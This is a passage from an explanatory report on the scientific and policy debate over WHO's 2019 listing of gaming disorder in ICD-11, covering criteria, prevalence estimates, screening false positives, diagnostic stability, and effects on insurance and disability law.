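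### The critics' letter and the quality of the research

In November 2016, 26 scholars wrote to WHO asking it to remove gaming disorder from the ICD-11 draft. They published the letter as *Scholars’ open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean et al., 2017). Ten commentaries followed, most of them supporting WHO. A larger group of critics answered these in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (van Rooij, Ferguson et al., 2018), and supporters replied again a few months later in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Rumpf, Achab et al., 2018).

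Both sides accepted that some people have serious problems with gaming. The critics doubted that these problems were a separate disorder, and thought the research was too poor to settle the question. Clinical studies were few and small, and survey respondents who gave joke answers could inflate the number of apparent addicts. Van Rooij and colleagues added that researchers had used parts of one data set on Singapore schoolchildren in at least 19 publications, often without making clear that the data came from the same study, so one study could look like many. Van Rooij and colleagues knew of only three publications in the field with open data and materials.

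Estimates of how common the disorder was also varied widely, from 0.7 to 27.5 percent in one review of 37 studies. Chivers (2021), a science journalist, reported that a later review for WHO found estimates from 0.21 to 57.5 percent in general populations. Some of that variation may be real, since the studies covered different ages and countries, but the range is too wide for them all to have been measuring the same thing.

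Saunders and colleagues replied that methods were improving. Newer surveys used representative samples, and some used statistical techniques that could pick out a group of troubled players without a cut-off chosen in advance. But their main answer came from clinics. Aarseth and colleagues had written that patients "can be hard to find", and the clinicians said this did not match their experience:

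- In Japan, one hospital began specialist treatment in 2011, and by 2016 there were 28 such facilities.
- A Hong Kong center received 308 referrals for problematic internet use in just over four years, 63 percent of them involving online gaming.
- In Germany, the number of specialized services for internet-related disorders, including gaming, rose fourfold between 2008 and 2015, according to Rumpf and colleagues.
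- At Geneva's university hospital, demand for help with gaming doubled in five years.

Some patients with gaming problems were very ill. *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* (Humphreys, 2019) describes a Geneva psychiatrist's account of a 22-year-old who had dropped out of school, refused to leave his room, played for 18 hours a day and had blood clots in his legs from sitting still.

The clinic figures show that patients exist and that many need help, but they are weaker evidence that gaming disorder is a distinct condition. Some of the figures cover all internet problems, the Geneva figure is unpublished, and a new clinic can attract people who would previously have sought help elsewhere or not at all. Van Rooij and colleagues also warned that news coverage might persuade patients and parents to blame gaming for a problem that had deeper causes.

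The ICD had no equivalent of the DSM's "conditions for further study", so WHO could not list gaming disorder provisionally while researchers improved the evidence. The critics took this as a reason to wait. They also doubted that a provisional listing had helped in the DSM. They argued that after 2013 researchers had mostly tested questionnaires based on the DSM's nine criteria, and few had asked whether those criteria were the right ones.

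### Borrowed criteria

Aarseth and colleagues' second objection was that the definition of gaming problems relied too heavily on criteria for drug use and gambling. Thinking about a game during the day, playing to cheer oneself up, or lying to one's parents about the hours may be normal for a teenager who loves games, even though similar behavior can be a sign of trouble in a gambler or drug user. Such criteria could therefore classify many healthy players as ill.

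This was a good objection to the DSM-5 list, but it applied less to WHO's definition. Saunders and colleagues denied that WHO had taken an "off-the-shelf" description from substance disorders, and the text supports them on several points. The three features that ICD-11 requires do not include preoccupation, deception, escape, tolerance or withdrawal. Musetti and colleagues note that deception and escape are also common among highly engaged players who have no addiction, so leaving them out probably reduced false positives.

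Musetti and colleagues cite a review which found that ICD-11 defines gaming disorder and gambling disorder in essentially identical terms, and that WHO had carried the gambling criteria over without a clear justification. The criteria may still be reasonable, since losing control and continuing despite harm are plausible signs of trouble with almost any activity. But because they are so general, they cannot show that gaming has much in common with gambling or drugs beyond the fact that some people overdo it.

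Supporters also had brain-imaging evidence for comparing gaming with gambling. Saunders and colleagues describe studies in which people with gaming disorder, like people with gambling disorder, responded more strongly to cues connected with the activity, were less sensitive to losses and made more impulsive choices. Like the brain studies of gamblers, these studies cannot show whether the differences came before the disorder or after it.

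### A disorder or a way of coping

The critics' third objection was that researchers did not agree on the symptoms. Aarseth and colleagues cited as proof a 2016 paper by 28 scholars, led by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Griffiths then signed both main replies defending WHO. He and others could evidently disagree with the DSM-5's criteria and still believe that the disorder existed. But Van Rooij and colleagues pointed out that even WHO's supporters disagreed about whether the problem was gaming in general, online gaming or internet use as a whole.

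Critics also asked whether gaming itself was the problem. Many heavy players who seek help also have depression, anxiety or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A depressed teenager may play all night because nothing else takes his mind off how he feels. If treating the depression also ended the excessive gaming, he would not need a second diagnosis. Van Rooij and colleagues suggested that clinicians test this before WHO created a new disorder.

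Rumpf and colleagues answered with a comparison to alcohol. People with depression or post-traumatic stress may start drinking to feel better and become dependent. The drinking then needs its own treatment, which can also relieve the depression. Poznyak made a similar point about gambling and opioid use disorders. He said that more than half of patients might have another condition, and that no one concluded their addiction wasn't real.

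The reply shows that a way of coping can turn into a disorder, but not how often this happens with games. Rumpf and colleagues said that clinicians often found they had to treat the gaming first because the patient could not manage everyday life. They cited no trial comparing this with treating the depression or anxiety first, and they acknowledged that studies of treatment for gaming disorder were scarce and limited. So no one had carried out the critics' proposed test by the time WHO made its decision.

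Van Rooij and colleagues also asked why WHO had singled out games. They searched a database of psychology research and found 229 articles on food addiction, 149 on video game addiction, 117 on sex addiction and 55 on exercise addiction. The count ignores the articles' quality, but it shows that the size of the literature alone could not explain the choice. WHO's experts chose gaming because clinicians and governments were more worried about it.

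### The case for a common definition

Supporters saw these gaps in knowledge partly as a reason to act. Susumu Higuchi, who ran the Japanese hospital program, told Humphreys that the lack of a clear definition made it harder to plan treatment, make policy and monitor the problem. With an agreed diagnosis, health services could count patients in the same way, train staff and compare treatments between countries. Rumpf and colleagues worried most that insurers might refuse to pay for treating a condition that was not officially recognized, and that clinicians would then have little reason to learn to treat it.

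Van Rooij and colleagues replied that people can get help without being ill. Families see therapists without having a "family disorder", and bereaved people can find specialist support. Rumpf and colleagues thought this comparison was out of touch with clinical practice, because services for bereavement and sexual assault respond to a sudden event rather than a lasting pattern of behavior.

Supporters were probably right that a listing would make treatment easier to organize. But WHO also requires sufficient evidence that a condition exists, and a shortage of clinic funding is not evidence of that. As critics observed, almost any social problem would be easier to fund if it had a diagnostic code.

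### Stigma, moral panic and ordinary players

Aarseth and colleagues also worried about the effect on people who had no problem with gaming. They predicted that a diagnosis would stigmatize millions of healthy children, cause fights between parents and children, and encourage authorities to restrict play. They described a "moral panic" about games, meaning public alarm far greater than the actual danger. In some countries, families had already sent children to "gaming-addiction camps" with military discipline, and reports of abuse had followed.

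Saunders and colleagues shared the concern about the camps, which they knew of no evidence to support, but rejected the letter's other objections. They wrote that millions of people drink without harm, yet nobody ignores alcoholism to spare those people's feelings. They also noted that none of the letter's signatories worked in Asia, where the problem seemed to be worst. They answered the suggestion that limits on screen time might violate children's rights with "It's called parenting." Rumpf and colleagues added that nobody would drop binge eating disorder from the ICD because it might embarrass people who eat a lot.

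Supporters relied mainly on the definition to protect ordinary players. Poznyak, who helped write both replies, defended it as strict enough to cover only extreme cases. A keen player who is neither distressed nor impaired does not have gaming disorder, even if his parents disapprove of the hobby.

That protects him from a careful clinician's diagnosis, but less so from people who have heard of the diagnosis and don't know its requirements. Van Rooij and colleagues called it "rather optimistic" to expect that only clinicians would use the label, given how newspapers wrote about games. They cited studies in which between 1.1 and 10.9 percent of players were highly engaged but had no significant impairment, and worried that others would mistake these players for addicts. Their fear was reasonable, but it was a prediction. The camps and South Korea's law blocking children from online games between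 midnight and 6 a.m. predated the listing, so neither could show what a listing would do.

Both sides appealed to caution. The critics wanted WHO to postpone the diagnosis because a mistake could harm healthy players. Rumpf and colleagues argued that without a diagnosis sick people might go untreated, and they cited the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection. Neither side could quantify the harm it feared, so better surveys alone would not have settled the argument.

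### The industry's campaign

The Entertainment Software Association (ESA), which represents American games companies, began its public campaign around the start of 2018. Its first statement compared gamers to avid sports fans (Palumbo, *ESA Strongly Encourages World Health Organization To Reconsider Its Gaming Addiction Classification*). On March 1, the ESA promoted a forthcoming paper by van Rooij and colleagues and called on WHO to halt its plan (New, 2018, *Video Gaming Industry Issues Attack On WHO’s Proposed Gaming Disorder Classification*). Later that year, an international industry coalition described the evidence as "highly contested and inconclusive" (Video Games Europe, *Global coalition expresses concerns on the inclusion of gaming*).

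On the day of the vote in 2019, industry associations from Europe, the United States, South Korea, Brazil and elsewhere asked WHO's members to re-examine the decision "at an early date". Their statement, the Entertainment Software Association's *Global Video Game Industry Calls Upon World Health Organization* (2019), also highlighted the parental controls and educational programs that companies offered. European companies then urged national governments, in Video Games Europe's *Disputed Gaming Disorder classification is unjustified*, to think carefully before putting the diagnosis into use.

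WHO had kept the industry out of the decision. Poznyak told GamesIndustry.biz that WHO's rules required it to avoid interference from anyone with a commercial interest in the outcome. He was willing to talk to companies about how they could reduce harm, but not about whether the disorder belonged in the ICD.

Rumpf and colleagues wrote that the gaming industry "may wish to diminish its responsibility" by denying that gaming disorder was a public health problem, and that the critics' arguments could help it do so. They compared this with the tobacco industry's tactics, which became known through lawsuits in the United States.

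The lobbying is well documented because the companies did it in public. They went further than the research they cited. According to Musetti and colleagues, the Entertainment Software Association (ESA) said that common sense and objective research "prove video games are not addictive". But Van Rooij and colleagues thought that some players were in real difficulty and that a case for the diagnosis might be made in the future.

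There is much less support for any suggestion that the critics worked for the industry. Aarseth and colleagues stated that they received no funding from media companies, and Rumpf and colleagues did not claim otherwise. One of the critics, the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski, pressed companies in his interview with GamesIndustry.biz to share their data and do some "soul searching" about loot boxes, virtual packages with random prizes. The comparison with tobacco was a warning about what games companies might do, and Rumpf and colleagues had no internal documents showing that the companies had done it.

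The industry's responsibility for how it designs games is also separate from whether the disorder exists. The ICD-11 definition describes the player's behavior, not the product. Clinicians who supported the listing were still concerned about design. Sophia Achab, the Geneva psychiatrist whom Humphreys interviewed, considered the type of game when assessing a patient's risk and regarded reward systems such as loot boxes as a red flag.

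### The charge of political pressure

Some critics accused WHO of yielding to governments. The main evidence is a 2016 email from Geoffrey Reed, the senior project officer for ICD-11's mental health chapter. Chivers quoted him as telling another psychologist that WHO was "under enormous pressure, especially from Asian countries" to include the disorder. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, identified the recipient as Christopher Ferguson, a leading critic. WHO declined to comment at short notice, and Reed had not replied to Chivers when the article appeared.

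Governments were also involved. Saunders and colleagues wrote that WHO had convened its meetings in response to member countries' concerns. They disclosed that authorities in Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong had helped convene the meetings, and that some participants had received travel money from their own governments. All the paper's authors had taken part in the meetings or prepared material for them. Many of those who signed the 2018 reply sat on a WHO advisory group on gaming disorder, and two were WHO employees. The signatories had relevant expertise, but they were defending a recommendation that many of them had helped make.

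None of this proves that pressure changed the outcome. Asian governments may have pressed hard because their clinics were seeing more patients. Saunders and colleagues put the rate at 10 to 15 percent of young people in East and Southeast Asia, compared with 1 to 10 percent in some Western countries. But Poznyak, a co-author, later told Humphreys that region made little difference. Poznyak also said he saw no influence of moral panic on the process. At the 2019 board meeting, the only government to speak directly about the disorder spoke against it.

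WHO could have answered the charge better if it had published its full reasoning. When Przybylski asked for the evidence behind the decision, WHO replied by email, according to Chivers, that documenting the rationale for each decision was "challenging, if not impossible". The meeting reports, commissioned reviews and published replies explain a good deal, but they do not show step by step how the experts weighed the weak studies against the strong ones, so outsiders cannot easily confirm or rule out political influence.

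### Internet gaming disorder since 2013

The American Psychiatric Association has not followed WHO in making gaming disorder an official diagnosis. In 2019 O'Brien told Humphreys that the status of Internet gaming disorder was under review and that the association could change it. The association's 2022 revised manual kept it among the conditions for further study, and *Conceptualization and Measurement of Withdrawal Symptoms in Gaming Disorder* (2026) still describes it that way.

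The next manual will be a "living document", published online and easier to update, according to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*. The association plans to rename it the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the 'bible' of psychiatry, unveiled* reports that the association wants to include biological markers and take more account of patients' social and economic circumstances. In May 2026, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* described a 17-member committee working on the new system. The association has set no strict timeline, so it has no deadline for deciding about gaming.

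Researchers have not yet met all the conditions that Petry and O'Brien set. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (2026) found that definitions still differed between studies, researchers lacked standard measures of the problem, and most of the reviews relied on surveys taken at a single point in time.

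## How criteria and cut-offs decide who counts as disordered

The DSM-5 and the ICD-11 define problem gaming differently, so a player can have a disorder under one manual but not the other. Researchers who turn those definitions into questionnaires choose what to ask and how many symptoms count as a disorder. These choices help explain why the rate of disorder is 1 percent in one survey and 10 percent in another.

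### The components model and its critics

Many questionnaires draw on the components model of addiction, which Mark Griffiths, one of WHO's defenders, developed. It holds that all addictions, with or without a drug, share six components. Musetti and colleagues describe how these apply to gaming:

- *Salience*: gaming dominates the person's thoughts, feelings and behavior.
- *Tolerance*: the person has to play for longer to get the same effect.
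- *Mood modification*: the person plays to change how they feel.
- *Withdrawal*: the person feels unwell or unhappy after stopping or cutting down.
- *Conflict*: gaming causes trouble with other people or inner turmoil.
- *Relapse*: the person tries to stop or cut down, then slips back into the old pattern.

Salience, tolerance and mood modification can also describe the healthy enthusiasts whom critics of the diagnosis wanted to protect. In one sample that Musetti and colleagues cite, 77.3 percent of regular gamers reported that games were often on their minds, so this symptom does little to distinguish the few players who are ill.

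Supporters can reply that the components belong together, and that three out of six do not make an addiction. Some researchers go further and separate "core" symptoms, such as conflict and withdrawal, from "peripheral" ones, such as tolerance and thinking about games. Musetti and colleagues describe a study that sorted online gamers into four groups. "Passionate" gamers played for more than four hours a day but had few psychological problems. "Preoccupied" gamers played much less but had high levels of anxiety and depression. "Disordered" gamers played for more than six hours a day and functioned worst. "Occasional" gamers had no notable problems. A measure based only on hours would have flagged the passionate players and missed the preoccupied ones.

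Satchell and colleagues (2021) parodied addiction questionnaires in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire*. They reworded questions from well-known social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends in person. The scale passed the usual statistical checks, and people's scores were fairly stable when they took it again four weeks later. Using the same kind of cut-off as the social media studies, the researchers classified 69 percent of their participants as addicted to their friends. Consistent scores and a cut-off are therefore not enough to establish that a scale measures an illness. This does not refute gaming disorder, because a real disorder can exist even if the questionnaire for it is bad.

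### Counting the combinations

The DSM-5 requires at least five of its nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, so 256 different combinations qualify. Two people with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. Gambling disorder requires only four of nine criteria, which allows 382 combinations, and two people with that diagnosis may share no symptoms.

Critics think a category this varied may mix different problems. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* reports this objection and answers that many other DSM-5 diagnoses are similarly varied. That is a fair argument against treating gaming differently, but the variety is still a problem for researchers.

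The ICD-11 requires all three features of gaming disorder, plus distress or impairment, so only one combination of features qualifies. Patients still differ because each feature is broad. "Impaired control" could describe someone who can't stop playing at night or someone who keeps starting games at work.

The DSM-5 list has rough equivalents of the three ICD-11 features: failing to cut down, losing interest in other activities and continuing despite harm. Only 57 of the 256 symptom combinations that meet the DSM-5 threshold include all three. The other 199 could lead to a diagnosis under the DSM-5 but not the ICD-11. Conversely, a player with those three symptoms and at most one other has too few for the DSM-5 but may qualify under the ICD-11.

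*Laxer Clinical Criteria for Gaming Disorder May Hinder Future Efforts* (Pontes, Schivinski and colleagues, 2019) argues that WHO relaxed the diagnosis by reducing the number of criteria, and that this could lead to overpathologizing. But WHO requires every criterion to be met, so having fewer of them does not necessarily make the diagnosis easier to satisfy.

The number of possible combinations also doesn't show how many people have each one. *The Clinical Consistency and Utility of ICD-11 Diagnostic Guidelines for Gaming Disorder* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested both definitions on 200 students aged 15 to 18 at a vocational school in China. The researchers deliberately included many students with high scores on an internet addiction test. Two psychiatrists saw each student together, one interviewing and the other observing, then made their diagnoses separately.

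The psychiatrists made 400 judgments under each manual. They diagnosed gaming disorder 86 times under the ICD-11 and internet gaming disorder 78 times under the DSM-5. In 72 cases they made both diagnoses. The two definitions therefore identified mostly the same students, and the ICD-11 was slightly more inclusive. But the same psychiatrist applied both definitions after the same interview, which probably made the results more alike.

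In this study, the diagnosis depended more on which psychiatrist made it than on which manual they used. Under the ICD-11, the psychiatrists who asked the questions diagnosed gaming disorder in 29 students, while those who observed diagnosed it in 57. Ma and colleagues measured agreement between psychiatrists with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.545 for the ICD-11, which is usually considered moderate, and 0.622 for the DSM-5, which is usually considered good.

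### Expert opinion on the criteria

Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues (2021), in *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, asked 29 international experts which symptoms should be included in the diagnosis. Most of the experts had both treated patients and published research on gaming. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the rest of the group's answers, and can then revise their own.

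The experts rated how important each criterion was in pathological gaming, how well it separated pathological from normal gaming, and how well it predicted that the problem would last. The researchers accepted a criterion if at least 80 percent of the experts called it very or extremely important, and rejected it if no more than 20 percent did. The table gives those percentages for the DSM-5 criteria on the first two questions.

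| DSM-5 criterion | Important in pathological gaming | Separates it from normal gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or endangered a relationship, job or education | 93% | 86% |
| Failed to cut down | 93% | 86% |
| Continues despite harm | 90% | 83% |
| Lost interest in other activities | 83% | 55% |
| Preoccupation | 76% | 31% |
| Withdrawal | 31% | 31% |
| Escape from bad moods | 24% | 10% |
| Deception | 10% | 17% |
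| Tolerance | 7% | 10% |

Three-quarters of the experts thought preoccupation important in pathological gaming, but fewer than a third thought it helped to tell patients from other players.

The experts rated the ICD-11 criteria much more favorably. At least 80 percent endorsed impaired control, continued gaming despite harm, and functional impairment on all three questions. The increasing priority given to gaming fell just short of 80 percent on two of them, at 79 and 76 percent. Castro-Calvo and colleagues concluded that the ICD-11 definition was likely to avoid pathologizing ordinary play, while some DSM-5 criteria might pathologize it.

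The researchers looked for candidates among scholars who had opposed the diagnosis as well as members of DSM and ICD working groups. The experts' agreement is good evidence of what specialists believe, but weaker evidence that they are right, because the panel already knew the ICD-11 definition and the Delphi method encourages people to move toward the group's view.

Some statistical studies also contradict the panel. Pontes and colleagues describe research in which tolerance and withdrawal were among the most useful symptoms for identifying disordered gamers. In their own survey of 3,377 Polish gamers, withdrawal together with loss of control was the strongest indicator. These results have a weakness too, because Pontes and colleagues counted people as disordered if they had five of the same nine symptoms, which made withdrawal part of the outcome it was used to predict. A better test would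 be whether a symptom predicts something outside the questionnaire, such as failing at school or needing treatment a year later.

### How prevalence changes with the rule and the sample

Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time. *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder*, a WHO-commissioned review, found widely varying prevalence estimates across 160 studies, which used 35 different methods to identify the disorder. A health professional applied the criteria in only 46 of the studies. None used the ICD-11 definition, which was still new.

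Researchers have to decide which answers count as symptoms. Pontes and colleagues used a questionnaire with five possible answers to each question, from "never" to "very often", and counted only "very often" as a symptom. This left 31 disordered gamers out of 3,377, or just under 1 percent. Someone who chose the second-highest answer to all nine questions would have been counted as having no symptoms.

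The wording of the questions also affects who counts as disordered. *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* used ICD-11 questions written for the study in 2018, because no existing scale covered the definition. One asked whether people continuously gave gaming priority over other hobbies and daily activities, and someone who is simply keen on gaming and content with their life might well say yes.

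Using the ICD-11 instead of the DSM-5 can halve the estimated rate of gaming disorder. *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young Adults in Singapore* found a rate of 10.3 percent under the DSM-5 and 5.0 percent under the ICD-11 in the same 2023 sample, with 82 people classified differently. The gap was wider in a Korean study of high-risk adolescents cited by *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder*, where 6.4 percent met the ICD-11 criteria and at least 32.4 percent met the DSM-5 criteria. Ma and colleagues' psychiatrists found no such gap, so its size seems to depend on both the criteria and how researchers apply them.

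Averages across many studies vary as well. The figures below come from reviews summarized in the 2026 overview.

| Population | Studies or samples | Average prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, all ages | 53 studies | 3.05% |
| Worldwide, stricter sampling only | Some of the same 53 studies | 1.96% |
| Young adults | 96 samples | 6.1% |
| Adolescents in China | 43 studies | 10% |
| Southeast Asia | 24 studies | 10.1% |

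Weak sampling probably inflates some estimates. An online survey that asks for gamers will attract keen ones, and in the review of young adults, samples made up only of gamers had higher rates than mixed samples. Larger samples had lower rates. The estimate fell from 3.05 to 1.96 percent under strict sampling, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 0.19 to 17.12 percent, so the true rate under strict sampling could be well above 3 percent.

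Publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, may also distort the estimates. PsyPost's *More than 6% of young adults suffer from internet gaming disorder* reports that it may have raised the young-adult estimate. However, when another team in the overview adjusted for missing studies, its estimate for adolescents and young adults rose from 9.9 to 13.1 percent, so the published figures aren't necessarily too high.

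Results are also hard to compare between countries. Musetti and colleagues cite research in which American, British and Indian gamers with the same underlying level of problems answered the questions differently. They also point out that a player whose government limits his hours may be unable to show tolerance, even if he wants to play more.

### Why most positive results can be wrong

Even a good questionnaire gives many false alarms when a disorder is rare. Suppose that 2 percent of people have gaming disorder, and that a questionnaire correctly identifies 90 percent of them (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 95 percent of everyone else (its *specificity*). These numbers are only an illustration. If 10,000 people fill it in, the results are:

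| | Has the disorder | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Negative result | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 people with a positive result, only 180 have the disorder, or about 27 percent. The general formula for this share, known as the *positive predictive value*, is:

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

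With the numbers above, this is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or about 0.27.

False positives outnumber the true cases because there are 49 healthy people for every ill one, so even a small error rate among the healthy affects many people. Raising the specificity to 99 percent would cut the false positives from 490 to 98, and about 65 percent of positive results would then be correct. In a clinic where 30 percent of patients have the disorder, about 89 percent of the original questionnaire's positive results would be correct, so a test that works well in a clinic can work badly in a school.

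A positive result is still a good reason for a proper assessment. But a survey that counted everyone with a positive result as a case would report a prevalence of 6.7 percent here, more than three times the true rate.

Nobody knows the exact sensitivity and specificity of a gaming questionnaire, because researchers have to measure them against a clinician's diagnosis, which can vary between clinicians. In Ma and colleagues' study, psychiatrists often disagreed after watching the same interview.

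### Whether the diagnosis lasts

If gaming disorder is more than a phase, many people who have it should still have it later unless they get help. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Which is more stable and specific*, followed 120 patients with problematic gaming and 159 gamers from the general population for a year. They used structured interviews, which ask everyone the same questions.

Musetti and colleagues report that 60.4 percent of the people with an ICD-11 diagnosis had a different diagnostic status a year later. Hong and colleagues give a figure of 34.7 percent for changes under the DSM-5. They concluded that the ICD-11 diagnosis might be more prone to change, though they found no statistically significant difference between the manuals in how diagnoses changed over the year.

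The ICD-11 requires all three of its features, which may explain part of the instability. Someone who loses one feature no longer qualifies, whereas someone with seven DSM-5 symptoms can lose two and keep the diagnosis. The ICD-11 also requires versions of the two least stable symptoms in the study, loss of interest in other activities and loss of control.

Hong and colleagues suggested that the many mild cases in their sample might also have contributed, since mild problems come and go more easily. The result is not unusual. *The temporal stability of problematic gaming and gaming disorder* (Sun, Ho and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies that followed gamers over time. About 43 to 45 percent of those who initially met the threshold still met it after one year, and 34 to 38 percent did after two. This makes problematic gaming less stable than schizophrenia or bipolar disorder but similar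 to gambling disorder. Most people in the combined analysis were adolescents, so the figures may not hold for adults.

Prevalence can stay steady while the people who meet the cut-off change. In *A longitudinal study of the individual‐ and group‐level problematic gaming*, 360 of 1,492 Swedish adolescents were problematic gamers in the first survey and 295 in the second, but only 166 were in both groups. *Gambling-like gaming, offline leisure, and help-seeking in problematic gaming among Flemish adolescents* found that between 1.5 and 1.9 percent of adolescent gamers were over the cut-off in each of three yearly surveys. Of those who took part in all three, 4.1 percent were over it at least once, but nobody was over it every time.

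Some of this movement may be measurement error. In the screening example, suppose that everyone fills in the questionnaire again a year later, when the same 200 people have the disorder. If the errors are random each time, 162 of the 180 true positives will test positive again, but only about 25 of the 490 false positives will. That is 28 percent of the original positives, although nobody has recovered. Real questionnaires probably make more consistent errors, because the same enthusiasts would tend to give the same answers, but a drop in positive results still doesn't prove that people got better.

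Sun and colleagues also found moderate or strong correlations between the severity of people's symptoms at the start and later on. People often crossed the cut-off, but those who started with more symptoms tended to have more later. A severity score may be more useful than a yes-or-no classification for research that follows people over time.

### A separate disorder or a sign of another one

Critics of the WHO listing suspected that heavy gaming was often a way of coping with another disorder. Musetti and colleagues describe a 2023 paper in which one of those critics, Christopher Ferguson, and his colleagues analyzed data on 3,034 adolescents in Singapore. Ferguson's team used structural equation modeling, which tests how well a proposed set of relationships fits the data. The team concluded that problematic gaming symptoms were mainly a consequence of other conditions, especially mood disorders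 and ADHD, and that young people were playing to cope.

The study had a large sample and collected data more than once, which makes it a better test than a single survey. But it seems to use the same data as *Problematic gaming in occasional, low, intermediate or heavy use gamers*, which came from yearly questionnaires at 12 Singapore schools between 2007 and 2009. If so, the children answered years before either manual had defined a gaming disorder, and the study could not test the ICD-11 definition directly. Nearly three-quarters of the children were boys, partly because three of the schools admitted only boys.

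A model in which depression leads to gaming can fit the data even if gaming also leads to depression. One review in the 2026 overview found that depression and internet gaming disorder each predicted the other. Like WHO's supporters, the overview says that a way of coping can become a disorder in its own right.

Musetti and colleagues suggest that distinctive brain findings could also answer Ferguson. They cite a study in which gaming images triggered a response in part of the parietal lobe in people with the disorder. People without the disorder did not show this response even after a long period of gaming, which suggests that heavy play alone did not cause the response. But another study they cite found no significant brain differences between regular gamers and those who met the DSM-5 threshold.

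Hong and colleagues' results partly support Ferguson, because ADHD was strongly linked to both gaming diagnoses. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a diagnosis in people with and without ADHD, was 75 for internet gaming disorder and about 117 million for the ICD-11 diagnosis. An odds ratio as large as the second usually means one of the groups had too few people for the calculation to work. The study is good evidence of a link with ADHD, but not of how strong the link is or which problem came first.

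### What recent reviews say about the evidence

The overview, published in September 2026, covered 51 reviews of gaming problems in adolescents and young adults. It estimated that 6 to 10 percent of people in these age groups worldwide have gaming disorder or internet gaming disorder, but rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. In the review of young adults, 38 of the 96 samples were low quality and 9 were high quality. More than a dozen of the 51 reviews had no quality assessment.

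The overview nevertheless treats disordered gaming as a real problem for some young people and calls for better criteria. In 2025, Musetti and colleagues considered the ICD-11 definition an important development but wanted more research on distinguishing gaming disorder from other conditions. Sun and colleagues asked for more rigorous long-term studies. The evidence that some players are seriously impaired is therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many are.

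### What a regulator can infer from a prevalence figure

Suppose a country has a million teenage gamers, and a survey using the questionnaire from the screening example reports that 6.7 percent of them have gaming disorder. A health ministry might plan for 67,000 patients, when the true number is 20,000. If the ministry knows how accurate the questionnaire is, it can correct the figure:

true prevalence = (reported prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

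This gives 0.017 ÷ 0.85, or 2 percent. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the specificity were 97 percent instead of 95, the same survey would imply a true prevalence of about 4.3 percent, or roughly 43,000 teenagers. To find out which estimate is closer, the ministry could pay clinicians to interview a random sample of people above and below the cut-off.

Changes over time are easier to interpret, provided the surveys use the same questions, cut-off and sampling method. A constant rate of false positives inflates every estimate but does not by itself make the estimates rise. Publicity can still make them rise if it makes people more willing to describe their gaming as an addiction.

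A prevalence figure does not identify the cause of the problem. If 5 percent of a game's players have a disorder, the game could be harmful, or people who already have problems could be drawn to it. A low rate does not show that the game is harmless either, since it may cause many players to lose sleep or money without giving them a disorder. Surveys of "addicted" chatbot users have the same limits, so a regulator that wants to restrict a feature needs evidence about what that feature does.

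## What a listed diagnosis changed in treatment and regulation

A diagnosis has practical effects only when other institutions use it. Insurers have to accept its code, statisticians have to count it, universities have to teach it, and lawmakers decide whether it brings any legal protection. Gambling has been an official diagnosis since 1980 and gaming since 2019, but some of these steps never followed for either.

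### Payment, statistics, research and training

Health insurers use ICD codes to decide what to reimburse, according to The Korea Times' *WHO recognizes gaming disorder as disease* (2019). Long, Bhad and colleagues (2022), in *Public health approaches and policy changes after the inclusion of gaming disorder*, expected the listing to entitle patients in some places to subsidized or insured treatment. Whether it does depends on each country's rules. In the United States, where medical bills still use ICD-10 codes, the listing created no new code for gaming. US federal law requires most health plans that cover mental disorders to do so on terms comparable to those for physical illness, but it does not require them to cover every diagnosis.

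The DSM-5 moved gambling disorder to its addictions chapter in 2013, but this made little difference to billing. The manual gives the disorder the code F63.0, ICD-10's existing code for pathological gambling, so bills still grouped it with impulse disorders such as kleptomania.

A listing also affects what governments count and therefore what they budget for, as The Korea Times' *S. Korea to discuss gaming disorder with game industry* (2019) notes. A hospital with no code for gaming disorder may record a patient under depression alone, which leaves the gaming problem out of the figures.

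Research can get funding without an official diagnosis. Long and colleagues report that the US government took an interest in research on screen media, including gaming problems, before the DSM had made any such diagnosis official. They considered training the biggest gap, and a diagnostic code does little for a patient whose doctor has never learned to recognize the condition.

### Compulsive gambling in American disability law

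The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects people from discrimination if a physical or mental impairment substantially limits a major part of their lives. Congress excluded some conditions by name, including compulsive gambling, kleptomania and pyromania (U.S. Code, *Definitions*, 2010). An employer who dismisses someone for having a gambling disorder, however severe, therefore does not violate this law.

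The statute's list of excluded conditions follows the DSM-III's grouping, and it did not change when the DSM later moved gambling to the addictions chapter. Wade (2015) argues in *Challenging the Exclusion of Gambling Disorder as a Disability* that gambling disorder would qualify as a disability if the law did not exclude it, and that Congress should remove the exclusion because scientists now understand the condition as an addiction.

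The word "addiction" would not decide the question, because the next line of the statute excludes disorders caused by current illegal drug use. Wade's case is stronger if the comparison is with alcoholism, which the law does not exclude and which, like most gambling, involves a legal activity. The Act does not mention gaming, so an employee with a gaming problem would not face the same barrier, but would still have to prove a serious impairment.

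### Treatment services after the gaming listing

Long and colleagues, who work in addiction medicine and supported the listing, described what had happened in their own six countries. Their account is an early one, published in 2022, the year ICD-11 took effect.

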